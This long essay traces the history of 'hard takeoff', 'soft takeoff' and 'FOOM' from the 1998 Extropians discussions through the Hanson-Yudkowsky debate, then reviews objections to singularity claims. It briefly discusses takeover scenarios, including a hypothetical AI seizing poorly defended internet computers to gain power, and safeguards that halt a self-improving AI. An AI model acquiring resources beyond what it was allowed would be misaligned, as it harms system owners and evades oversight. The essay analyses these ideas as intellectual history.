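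The mathematics gives less support to the claim about prediction. A formula that stops working at a certain date doesn't show that what comes after is unpredictable, because another formula may well work. The 1960 formula can't give the population of 2040, but demographers can forecast it fairly well, because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born.

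## Where "hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "FOOM" came from

People who expect progress to become extremely fast disagree about how long the acceleration will take and how much warning there will be. Since the late 1990s, they have used the aviation term *takeoff* for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A "hard" takeoff is abrupt and a "soft" one takes years or decades, though writers differ on the boundary between them. "FOOM" is an informal word for a sudden takeoff caused by recursive self-improvement, usually within a single project.

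### Spikes and swells

In May 1998 some members of the Extropians' mailing list used a different pair of words. One of them, Dan, called a nearly instantaneous singularity the "spike" and a historically rapid but not instant one the "swell". By his account, the spike would happen because people and computers working together would become more intelligent, then use the extra intelligence to find and remove whatever was holding them back.

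Dan had taken "spike" from Broderick's book, and Broderick was a little worried about the result. Broderick (1998) replied in *Spike or Swell* that he had only wanted a catchy synonym for Vinge's singularity. He didn't expect the change to happen overnight or even within a year, and he thought nobody could yet tell whether it would swell or jut "straight up out of the ground". So about a year after the book came out, "spike" was already coming to mean the fastest version of the event rather than the event in general.

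"Takeoff" appears that September, in the discussion of Vinge's concept. In his comment, written before the open discussion began on 6 September, Hanson mentions a "soft take-off" that takes "about a century" and says Vinge expects something much faster. Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks, as he did with many of Vinge's words, so Vinge had probably already used the term.

"Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" appear together in a message from Vinge that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998. This is the earliest dated use of the pair found so far, but Hanson's quotation marks suggest it wasn't the first.

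### Vinge's three futures

"For planning purposes", Vinge's message sorts the possible futures into three:

- The singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- There is a hard takeoff.
- There is a soft takeoff.

Vinge didn't define the two takeoffs, but he thought that many different mechanisms could produce each of them. AI had a high chance of producing a hard one. Technology that amplifies human intelligence might develop slowly and then turn explosive, and it could surprise the public by coming out of research that didn't seem relevant. The gentlest route was "Metaman", Gregory Stock's name for a global organism that people and their machines form together. (Somebody in the audience in 1982 had told Vinge that this version happened centuries ago.)

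In the same message, Vinge ranked the outcomes. First was a very hard, or extremely sudden, takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning huge numbers of small processors working together. No singularity at all came second, and intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third, after which the list ends in an ellipsis. Most people who hear "hard takeoff" now picture a single AI in one laboratory rewriting itself, which isn't among the outcomes Vinge named.

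### From a glossary entry to a hundred hours

Yudkowsky, who took part in the 1998 discussion, was soon planning to build such a machine himself. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a "seed AI" that starts out less intelligent than people and redesigns itself until it surpasses them, but does not call this process a takeoff. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005.

In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long work on designing benevolent AI, followed with a definition (Yudkowsky, 2001). Its glossary defines a hard takeoff as a scenario in which a mind becomes superintelligent, or nearly so, "over the course of days or hours". The mind may start at or below human level, whereas most later definitions measure from human level. The definition mentions neither self-improvement nor a single project, although the glossary entry refers readers to Yudkowsky's writings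 on seed AI.

The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff". This is understandable because Yudkowsky was using "hard takeoff" to plan for an emergency, and a change that takes thirty years doesn't require emergency safeguards. He called a system "Singularity-safed" if a hard takeoff could begin at any moment without automatically causing a catastrophe. One way to achieve this was a "controlled ascent" feature, which would save the AI's state and halt it if its improvement suddenly accelerated. Another was to teach a young AI to slow down and ask for directions.

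*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), a paper about how quickly research now spreads, credits Yudkowsky with coining "the notion of a 'hard takeoff' or FOOM". This is wrong for "hard takeoff", since Vinge's message is almost three years older than the glossary, and Yudkowsky was posting to the same discussion when it arrived. The paper also ties the term to machine intelligence that expands its powers faster than exponentially, a condition found in neither Vinge's message nor the glossary.

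Vinge gave his own definitions at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005. In a soft takeoff the complete transition takes years, while in a hard takeoff it takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", with no obvious precursors. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which a biologist's engineered cells become intelligent, so the term still wasn't limited to computers.

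The lack of warning signs worried him at least as much as the speed. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which would be more like a natural disaster than a social change and might give no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake. He imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that went further than anyone intended, or at the chaotic climax of an arms race.

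Vinge advised encouraging intelligence amplification to get a soft takeoff, since researchers who were becoming smarter themselves might keep up with events. He admitted that this might not slow the transition at all, but hoped it would allow some thoughtful control. So "soft" already meant more to him than "long", and he would apparently have accepted a short transition if people could follow and steer it.

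### Where hard ends and soft begins

Other people soon took positions between a takeoff of a hundred hours and one of several years. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected a "semihard" takeoff, lasting about five years. J. Storrs Hall, another AI researcher and later president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, doubted that a new AI would do everything for itself. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, a reply to Hall, presents his argument using the example of computer chips. An AI is better off buying chips from Intel than making them, because however much it improves at making chips, Intel will be improving too.

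The essay accepts that a superintelligent machine would begin by trading, and says the obvious course would be to share technology with Intel. But if anti-trust regulators blocked the deal and the machine found Intel's progress too slow, it might develop its own chips and overtake the company. This is a fair reply about a machine that is already far ahead of everyone. Hall's argument is stronger at the start of a takeoff, when the rest of the economy is still much better than the machine at nearly everything.

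Goertzel and Hall both take moderate positions. Goertzel's is about how long a takeoff would last (five years), while Hall argues that the AI would depend on other people's progress, which might be fast or slow.

Later reference works didn't agree on limits. An older version of LessWrong's *AI takeoff* page allows a hard takeoff to last for months. Bostrom's 2014 book, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, uses three speeds instead of two. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a short range but says there is no precise boundary.

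| Source | Hard or fast | In between | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | days or hours | – | – |
| Vinge, 2005 | perhaps under 100 hours | – | years |
| Goertzel | – | about five years ("semihard") | – |
| LessWrong, older page | minutes, days or months | – | years or decades |
| Bostrom, 2014 | minutes to days | months or years ("moderate") | decades or centuries |
| Sarma, 2017 | minutes, hours or days | – | – |

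A six-month takeoff is hard by LessWrong's older definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and Vinge's 2005 definitions don't cover it. A five-year takeoff is soft by Vinge's definition, semihard by Goertzel's and moderate by Bostrom's. Two people who both predict "a soft takeoff" may therefore mean periods that differ in length by a factor of ten or more.

### FOOM

FOOM is a sound effect, like "boom" or "whoosh". In an early use, in an essay of September 2007, Yudkowsky made the strong claim about the intelligence explosion by writing that the feedback cycle "goes FOOM, like a chain of nuclear fissions gone critical". The word therefore referred to a mechanism as well as a speed, whereas "hard takeoff" in 1998 had referred only to a speed.

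The capital letters in FOOM led some people to take it for an acronym. In July 2011 a reader of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* page asked what it stood for, after skimming several of the debate posts and finding that everybody used the word as if its meaning were obvious. An editor answered that it was "not an acronym", but shorthand for a hard takeoff intelligence explosion, and redirected FOOM to the site's page on the intelligence explosion.

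People have since used "FOOM" more loosely. According to a later version of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page, people sometimes casually call AI takeoff "AI FOOM", and the page's definition of takeoff includes self-improvement that lasts for decades. Taken literally, this would allow "FOOM" to describe a decades-long process, although the sound effect suggests a sudden one.

### What the 2008 debate changed

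The word "foom" spread through a long exchange of posts between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and its foreword equates "foom" with generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson used the word more broadly, and titled a post about his scenario of an economy of simulated human brains "Emulations Go Foom". Yudkowsky didn't count that scenario as an intelligence explosion.

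The debate's more useful contribution was to separate how fast a takeoff happens from who takes off. Hanson had raised this distinction in June 2008, in a reply to a post by Yudkowsky. He said that Yudkowsky had explained what his theory implied for growth rates but not for "transition inequality", meaning how far the winners of the transition would pull ahead of everybody else. In that post, Yudkowsky had written that a self-improving AI would not need to cooperate with large societies of equals, but called this "a separate topic".

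In November, Hanson made the question concrete by imagining a company, UberTool Corp, that improves a set of tools by using them on one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to stay closed until it can burst out and dominate most industries. The fast loop of improvement doesn't require this secrecy. A company with the same loop could sell every new tool as soon as it was ready, and its customers would then speed up along with it.

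Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards or when they need supplies from one another. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Farming and industry both raised the growth rate enormously, so growth can speed up greatly without one competitor eliminating the rest.

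Hanson had called this list "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky, who used "Friendly" for an AI's values and behaviour, complained that the title was needlessly confusing and should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He said an AI more powerful than everyone else could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Once the wording was clearer, he agreed with Hanson's factors and added more of his own. He still used the distinction in his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, which has a section called "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

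### Four questions in one word

The older LessWrong page shows how much "hard takeoff" had come to include. It describes a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, probably through recursive self-improvement. Those are answers to four questions:

- Duration: how long does the passage to superintelligence take?
- Abruptness: does it begin with a sharp change of pace, or do people see it building up?
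- Mechanism: what makes the machines more capable?
- Locality: does one project pull ahead, or does the change spread through the economy?

Duration and abruptness are the easiest to confuse. A rocket reaches orbit in about nine minutes, but people near the launch site can see the preparations for months. One reader of the 2008 debate took "hard takeoff" to mean "foom without warning". The reader argued that if an AI had to become clever enough to rewrite an AI textbook before it took off, people might get years or decades of warning, however fast the takeoff was. Vinge's 2005 definition requires both a short transition and no obvious precursors, so it doesn't cover a takeoff with only one of them.

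Sarma argues that takeoff speed refers to changes in the AI's intelligence, not in the world around us, and that the comparison with a physical explosion is misleading. A machine might go from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon without causing any physical damage. Sarma concludes that if the designers get the machine's values right and those values stay stable, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one. This reverses Vinge's preference, but only under a condition that is difficult to check in a hard takeoff, since nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

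"Fast" can mean fast by the clock or fast compared with people. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares an ordinary and a superintelligent agent in a simulated search for productive actions. The superintelligent agent finishes 1.8 times as fast on an easy task and 7.5 times as fast on a harder one with many false leads. The ratio rises because the ordinary agent slows from roughly 22 steps to roughly 98, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changes, from 12 steps to 13. The paper points out that fast-takeoff scenarios assume both a large advantage and a short time, but in the simulation, the advantage can grow without the time getting any shorter.

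*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists three ways a hard takeoff could happen: the AI might find abundant hardware to run on, develop faster hardware, or write smarter software. Only the last is an intelligence explosion. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a mixed case in which an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned changes to itself, but then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Acquiring them isn't self-improvement in his sense, but the extra computing power might be enough to set off runaway self-improvement.

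In the 2016 model, a hard takeoff is one that leaves no opportunity for human intervention and is "by definition" too quick even for enhanced humans, regardless of how many hours or days it takes. This definition is practical, but it makes the hardness of a takeoff depend on the people as well as the machine. A government with a plan and a working off switch might be able to intervene in a three-week takeoff, even if a government without them might fail to intervene in one that took three years. If Vinge's amplified researchers did keep up with a takeoff, it would not count as a hard one.

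Three imaginary cases show how the answers can vary. In the first, a company's AI rewrites its own code over a weekend and becomes superintelligent before anyone else notices. In the second, programmers finish the first human-level AI when computers are far more powerful than it needs. Within days they are running millions of copies, each much faster than a person, but nobody has made the program cleverer. Vinge would have called this weak superhumanity. In the third, AI takes over a growing share of AI research in hundreds of companies. Each generation helps design the next, and competitors copy every advance within months.

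| Scenario | Duration | Abruptness | Mechanism | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rewrites itself over a weekend | days | sudden | recursive self-improvement | one project |
| Human-level AI meets spare computers | days or weeks | sudden, though people could measure the spare capacity beforehand | many fast copies of the same program | one project, or many if the program leaks |
| AI gradually takes over AI research | thirty years | gradual | recursive self-improvement | spread through the economy |

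Only the weekend scenario is a FOOM in the usual sense. The spare-computer scenario is an equally hard takeoff if only duration counts, and the thirty-year scenario has the same feedback loop as the weekend one. Proof that no program can improve its own design would rule out the weekend and thirty-year scenarios, but not the spare-computer one. The scenario Vinge favoured in 1998 would need another row, because it was very sudden and spread over many machines.

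### When "slow" means sooner

Many people now say "fast" and "slow" instead of "hard" and "soft", and the later LessWrong page treats the two pairs as equivalent. This change has itself caused confusion. Paul Christiano used "slow takeoff" for smooth progress, in which AI has large effects on the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. The LessWrong writer Raemon, who thinks Christiano popularised the term, recalls in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* assuming for a long time that a slow takeoff took more calendar time.

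Smooth progress might well lead to superintelligence earlier than a sudden takeoff would. In a smooth takeoff, researchers can use AI to build better AI along the way, whereas in a sudden one it contributes little until near the end. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to speed up research steadily from 2028 and lead to superintelligence in 2036. Another expects little to happen until 2045, and then superintelligence within a week. The forecaster who predicts a "slow" takeoff expects superintelligence nine years sooner. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time.

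Christiano summarized this as "slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky (2021) called the phrasing disingenuous because it treats the date of superintelligence's arrival as fixed, so that a slow takeoff means large effects before then. Yudkowsky objected that the date depends on what you believe about how machine intelligence grows. He would draw the slow curve so that it starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later, which means a slow takeoff does finish later, as the word "slow" suggests.

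The length of a takeoff and its date are separate predictions, so a "slow" takeoff could start early or late. A commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* points out that one person can, without contradiction, expect FOOM next week while another expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200. Anyone who infers one prediction from the other has to say what they are holding constant.

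Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "hard" and "soft", and rejects "continuous" and "discontinuous" because people won't use words with so many syllables. A reader of the post suggested a grid of rapid or gradual takeoff against soon or late onset, which would at least separate speed from date. "Hard" and "soft" don't sound like dates either, but anyone who uses them still has to explain whether a hard takeoff is short, unexpected, self-driven or confined to one laboratory.

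## Objections aimed at the wrong claim

People who read about the "singularity" in the news can hardly tell which claim a sceptic disputes. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a short news item from 2011, defines it as the time when AI becomes greater than human intelligence. The writer adds that nobody has any idea what happens afterwards, and that the current debate is about when it will come. The sceptics in the story, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, disputed only the date, but a reader could easily have thought they rejected the whole idea.

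### "Exponentials end"

The most common objection is probably that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. *The notion of singularity ... is a religion* (Mark, 2019), a post on a statistics blog, recommends an essay by Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab partly because it makes this point. A blunter version of the objection is that Moore's law is over.

This is a good objection to the dates Kurzweil gets by extending curves. He and Modis have argued at length about the shape of those curves.

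The biologist PZ Myers criticized the same claim more precisely. Kurzweil had complained that Myers misreported his forecast, which was that people would understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades, not one. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that he didn't care. The correction didn't answer his objection, which was that Kurzweil had no reason to name a date at all, apart from a "vague mantra" about exponential growth.

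None of this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion much. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, defended that claim in a 2012 book chapter, which opened with a list of things they would not assume. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, posted online, Muehlhauser says they won't assume that Moore's law continues, that hardware determines progress in software, that trends are exponential rather than logistic, or even that progress speeds up. They compare the explosion to the evolution of eyes, which came about by many different paths. Proof that Moore's law is over would therefore not contradict their case.

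The objection does matter to the explosion if hardware is the bottleneck. An AI that can improve its software only by running large experiments needs more computing power for each round, and if chips stop getting cheaper, each round costs more and probably takes longer. An S-curve also matters if it flattens out below superintelligence. But in Yudkowsky's strong claim, the rise already stops at physical limits, so a critic who points out that limits exist, or that nothing can become infinite, also has to say roughly where the rise would stop.

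These objections don't count against the event horizon thesis, because a smarter-than-human mind would be just as hard to predict if chips stopped improving the day after somebody built it.

### The complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Microsoft co-founder Allen and his colleague Greaves (2011), is the best-known reply to Kurzweil. They start from a definition that combines several claims: machines get smarter at an accelerating pace until they surpass all human capabilities, and this is called a singularity because no one can predict what follows. They don't argue against most of this. They "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", but think it is a very long way off.

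AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They argue that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They doubt that any of these will happen by 2045.

Their reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more complicated. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Breakthroughs also don't arrive when predicted, and occasionally a new theory forces scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

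In his rebuttal, reprinted in the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complained that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain too complicated. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which holds a fairly modest amount of information, so much of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeated patterns.

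This limits how much there is to discover, but not how long discovering it takes. The rules of Go fit on one page, yet after more than two thousand years people were still discovering how to play it well.

AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves had not given enough support for anyone to judge whether progress was too slow. Both sides accepted much the same facts about computers and disagreed largely about how science advances. Fisher and Severini (2025) think this is typical. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that the prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change and only secondarily about the machines.

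Most AI progress since 2011 has come from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data. That is closer to creating something from scratch than to figuring out how the brain works, so the brake applies to an approach that AI developers largely didn't take.

Supporters of the intelligence explosion idea tended to be unconcerned by the article. When somebody posted it on LessWrong under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a reader objected to the words "on schedule" because, as far as they could tell, more people on the site believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's schedule.

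That was too quick, because rising difficulty is a problem for a feedback loop as well as for a timetable. In *New report*, which announced his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky says the central question is whether the process of reinvesting intelligence will "die out or blow up". The complexity brake is an argument that it will die out, even if Allen and Greaves didn't use it that way.

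To see how strong the brake would have to be, suppose the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The next table shows how long the doublings take if a fixed team of people does all the work, and if the AI does it, with its ability doubling each time.

| Doubling | People, 1.5 times the work | AI, 1.5 times the work | AI, 3 times the work |
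|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 1.5 years | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 3rd | 2.25 years | under 7 months | 2.25 years |
| 10th | 38 years | 4 weeks | 38 years |

Growing difficulty can disrupt the schedule of human progress while the AI keeps speeding up. The AI would slow down only if each step took more than twice as much work as the last.

Part of the complexity brake may also apply only to people. The subject gets harder for everybody, as Thorstad argues about research in general, but human researchers also specialise because nobody can learn a whole field in one lifetime. A machine that could master every speciality at once wouldn't have that problem. So the brake bears on both claims, but its effect on the feedback loop is harder to estimate because the evidence comes from human scientists.

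### Far away or impossible?

*The Singularity Is Far* (2008) is the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to Kurzweil. Aaronson accepts that superintelligent AI and uploaded brains are compatible with all known laws of physics, and says they might even happen if humanity survives long enough. But he is not at all convinced that they are near, "where 'near' means before 2045, or even 2300".

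He gives five reasons, and they don't all concern the date:

- **Easier questions come first.** People can't yet answer many simpler questions that they would probably have to answer before building a human-level AI. Computer scientists are used to stating a problem perfectly and having no clue how far off the solution is.
- **The goal may turn out to be wrong.** The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover some unexpected reason not to pursue it.
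- **Other people are working on it.** Aaronson thinks that a few should, as a few should worry about asteroids, which leaves him free to do something else.
- **The Doomsday Argument.** If civilisations usually grow exponentially until they destroy themselves, most people who ever live will be born shortly before the end. So our own position in history gives us no reason to expect a glorious future.
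- **Experience of AI research.** He had worked in the field and found plenty of exciting progress, but forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away.

The first and last of these are about timing. The Doomsday Argument gives a reason to doubt that people will ever reach the singularity, and the other two are about what to want and how to spend one's time. None of them gives a reason to think that a self-improving AI, once it existed, would fail to take off. Aaronson doesn't claim that they do, but readers who cite his essay against "the singularity" might.

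Yudkowsky answered in the comments and partly agreed. He thought Moore's law was useless for predicting AI, but he accused Aaronson of confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was a long way off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still looked that way when they were five years off.

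This seems right, and Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia looks less plausible now than when he made it. But the reply counts equally against Kurzweil's date, since it implies that nobody could have known enough in 2005 to choose 2029.

Aaronson also makes an objection that doesn't depend on when AI arrives. The one notion he has "real trouble with" is that future AIs will be as far beyond our comprehension as we are beyond a dog's. Like Sullivan in 1998, he relies on the fact that general-purpose computers can all simulate one another, so people could in principle understand the history made by much faster minds, but only by playing it "in extreme slow motion". Understanding it that slowly wouldn't help a forecaster, but the argument counts against the strong event horizon thesis.

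One commenter objected that the growth Kurzweil describes is exponential, so it can't produce a singularity. Aaronson defended the word, saying one might expect a literal singularity if civilisation went through a series of exponential explosions, each on a shorter timescale than the last. He thought Kurzweil's error was being too optimistic about technology.

### Machines that don't understand

Several well-known philosophical arguments conclude that computers can't have minds like ours. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that human intelligence is a classical computation, or that intelligent machines will be conscious or understand anything. They consider such questions mostly irrelevant, so the objections of Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, Block, Penrose, and Van Gelder and Port "are not objections to the singularity".

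This is clearly right for John Searle's objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The man's written answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. If a machine designs a better chip without understanding what a chip is, engineers still have a better chip, and the loop can continue. Chalmers, best known for his work on how hard consciousness is to explain, also leaves consciousness out of his definition of a singularity. In his 2012 reply to critics, he defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

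The list is a bit too long, however. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer program can prove. Most logicians think the argument fails, but if it worked, it would show that ordinary computers can't do something people can do. Muehlhauser and Salamon define AI as a system that at least matches people in virtually all domains of interest, and mathematics is presumably one of them. Hubert Dreyfus also argued that the AI programs of the time would fail at things people do well. These claims about performance bear on the first step of Good's argument and on Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

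Muehlhauser and Salamon have a partial answer to Penrose. They don't assume that the brain is a classical computer, so they can allow for a machine that uses whatever physics Penrose thinks the brain uses. An intelligence explosion would then still be possible, but it would need a different kind of hardware that is so far hypothetical.

(They also list three meanings of "technological singularity" and then, two paragraphs later, dismiss objections to "the singularity" without saying which. One reader of the draft suggested writing "a singularity caused by an intelligence explosion" instead.)

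Consciousness does matter to people who hope to survive by uploading their minds. If a computer copy of a brain has no experiences, anyone who uploads and discards the original has died, however clever the copy is. Consciousness also matters to how people should treat machines. Aaronson writes that if machines pressed for their rights with originality, humour and wit, we would have to grant those rights, and Searle's view would then look like xenophobia. These are serious questions, but we could answer them all without learning anything about how fast machine intelligence will grow.

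### "We're already in one"

Some people say the singularity has already happened. Sullivan (1998) argued this on the Extropians' mailing list under the heading "Singularity: been there, done that". He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier processing. He argued that language, money, writing and law let people form organisations far more capable than any member, and that these had already changed the world quickly and unequally.

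He also doubted that connecting brains directly would add as much as people expected. It would be revolutionary for individuals, but above the level of the individual the process would be much the same as in the West of the 1990s, and an economist might see only a modest rise in output.

Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, extended the idea to prediction. He thought internet civilisation must already be incomprehensible to some people, who were therefore looking at a singularity from the outside. He also thought the singularity would always lie in the future, because people see further as they advance. Broderick replied sarcastically that such people showed their awe by using words like "geek" and "nerd".

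Sullivan's examples are good evidence for the core claim of accelerating change, that technology and institutions build on themselves. They don't show that the other two claims have come true. The event horizon thesis is about minds more intelligent than ours, whereas the people Lorrey describes lack only experience with computers and could learn to use them.

The intelligence explosion depends on a loop that companies don't complete, because they can hire more people and buy them better tools but can't redesign their brains. The same dispute arose ten years later in the comments on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. One reader argued that computers had been helping to design computers for decades, and that brains had been shaping the next generation of brains through sexual selection for much longer. Yudkowsky answered that neither process lets a mind rewrite its own basic methods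 of thinking, so we can't use old trends to predict what happens when one does. The reader conceded that the loop would run much faster once people dropped out of it.

Sullivan's argument contains a better one. If organisations count as superhuman minds, then such minds have existed for centuries without setting off an intelligence explosion. That is some evidence against the idea that any superhuman mind will set one off, but it isn't strong, because a large company doesn't think any faster than its staff and nobody can copy it overnight.

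### Geek religion

In the 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky adds a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he calls Apocalyptism, to his three schools. He imagines someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and takes in none of the three theses. This person gathers only that some crazy nerds expect an "unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen, and decides that the Singularity is a religion for geeks.

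He is right that it's a different kind of thing. It describes the people who believe the other three, which are claims about the future. It isn't an objection to any of those claims until somebody says what those people got wrong.

Many critics have made the comparison with religion more carefully. The novelist Doctorow, introducing an interview with Kurzweil in *Thought Experiments*, said he couldn't tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* describes Vinge's 1993 essay as reading like a mixture of science fiction and secular prophecy. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, attributes the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. According to Geraci and Robinson, the popular-science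 claims of Moravec and Kurzweil borrow their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation.

In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) responds to journalists who ask whether the singularity is a "Rapture of the Nerds". One of his routes to superhuman intelligence is "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and he thinks that if it resembles any religion, it is animism. He concludes that there are "religious analogies in all directions" because technology now bears on the deepest questions about the mind. This doesn't really answer Geraci's point, because one scenario's resemblance to animism doesn't show that the others owe nothing to Revelation.

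A simpler reply is that an idea's origin doesn't matter. In 2011, readers of LessWrong discussed an essay by the novelist Charlie Stross about Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian religious thinker who hoped that science would resurrect the dead. One commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, who was not especially sympathetic to transhumanism, called the argument "guilt-by-association". Another said that transhumanism's roots would be relevant only if modern transhumanists shared some of Fedorov's mistaken beliefs, and that a critic couldn't simply count transhumanism itself as one of them. Commenters also discussed a paper by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, who call belief in the Singularity fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith. One commenter argued that if they think the event improbable, they should give their reasons and leave out the label.

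The charge that belief in a singularity is religious does not show that the belief is false. Kepler had religious reasons for expecting harmony in the heavens, but his laws of planetary motion are still correct.

The critics can fairly respond, though, that they are talking about habits of reasoning as well as the origins of ideas. Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, says that both the tone and the "very weak" arguments remind him of prophecy. Bess, in *Appendix L*, compares Kurzweil's story with those of the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin. He sees much to commend in such a story, which promises that a future state will make sense of all the suffering in history. But people who badly want a conclusion tend to accept thin evidence for it. The journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* finds religious themes even in openly atheist communities that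 set out to perfect human reasoning, so a community's stated commitment to reason doesn't show that it is free of them.

Hope can bias a forecast most where the forecaster has to use judgement. Kurzweil had to choose which milestones to plot and how much computing power would count as the Singularity, and Aaronson mentions that Kurzweil was taking hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chance of living to see it. These are reasons to check his dates with extra care. People who argue for an intelligence explosion also use judgement, for example when they guess how many further improvements each improvement will trigger. But anyone can examine the steps of Good's argument, and they are no weaker when an enthusiast repeats them.

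Aaronson handled this better than most. By the time he called it the "Singulatarian religion", he had spent several pages explaining why he disagreed with it. (Even the insult has its critics. A reader of Mark's post objected to using "religion" as a synonym for irrational belief, and Mark agreed.)

### The same mistake among supporters

Supporters also use evidence for one claim to defend another. Eden and colleagues describe an "Argument from Acceleration", in which advocates of the singularity argue that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades, and that the result will be a radical transformation. The evidence is trend curves in computing and economics. Yet the same chapter describes singularity hypotheses as referring to "two distinct and very different scenarios", one about self-improving software and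 the other about enhanced humans. A curve showing cheaper chips doesn't favour either scenario, and it doesn't show that software will start to improve itself.

Finney offered a more careful version on the Extropians' list in 1998. If Moore's law and economic growth continued, he wrote, computers would hold most of the world's thinking power within a few decades, and later billions of times as much as humanity. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if this was right, it gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. The gap he had found in the argument was that steady doubling eventually produces enormous numbers without the doublings speeding up, which an explosion requires.

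On 18 September Hanson criticised Yudkowsky's calculation in which computers design faster computers until speed becomes infinite. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power. He also argued that no one would expect that time to halve if twice as many people worked on computers next year.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the calculation was only an illustration of positive feedback and did "not describe a plausible situation". He then turned from speed to prediction, asking whether Hanson would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would look as if it had been through a singularity, "in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". If so, Yudkowsky said, Hanson admitted that a singularity was possible and merely wanted it to happen at a comfortable pace.

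But Hanson's objection was about the pace of change. Someone can believe that the world of the year 1,000,000 would baffle us and also that computers will never double in power every month. Yudkowsky did go on to give a relevant argument, which didn't rely on unknowability. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, progress will depend on how far it has already gone.

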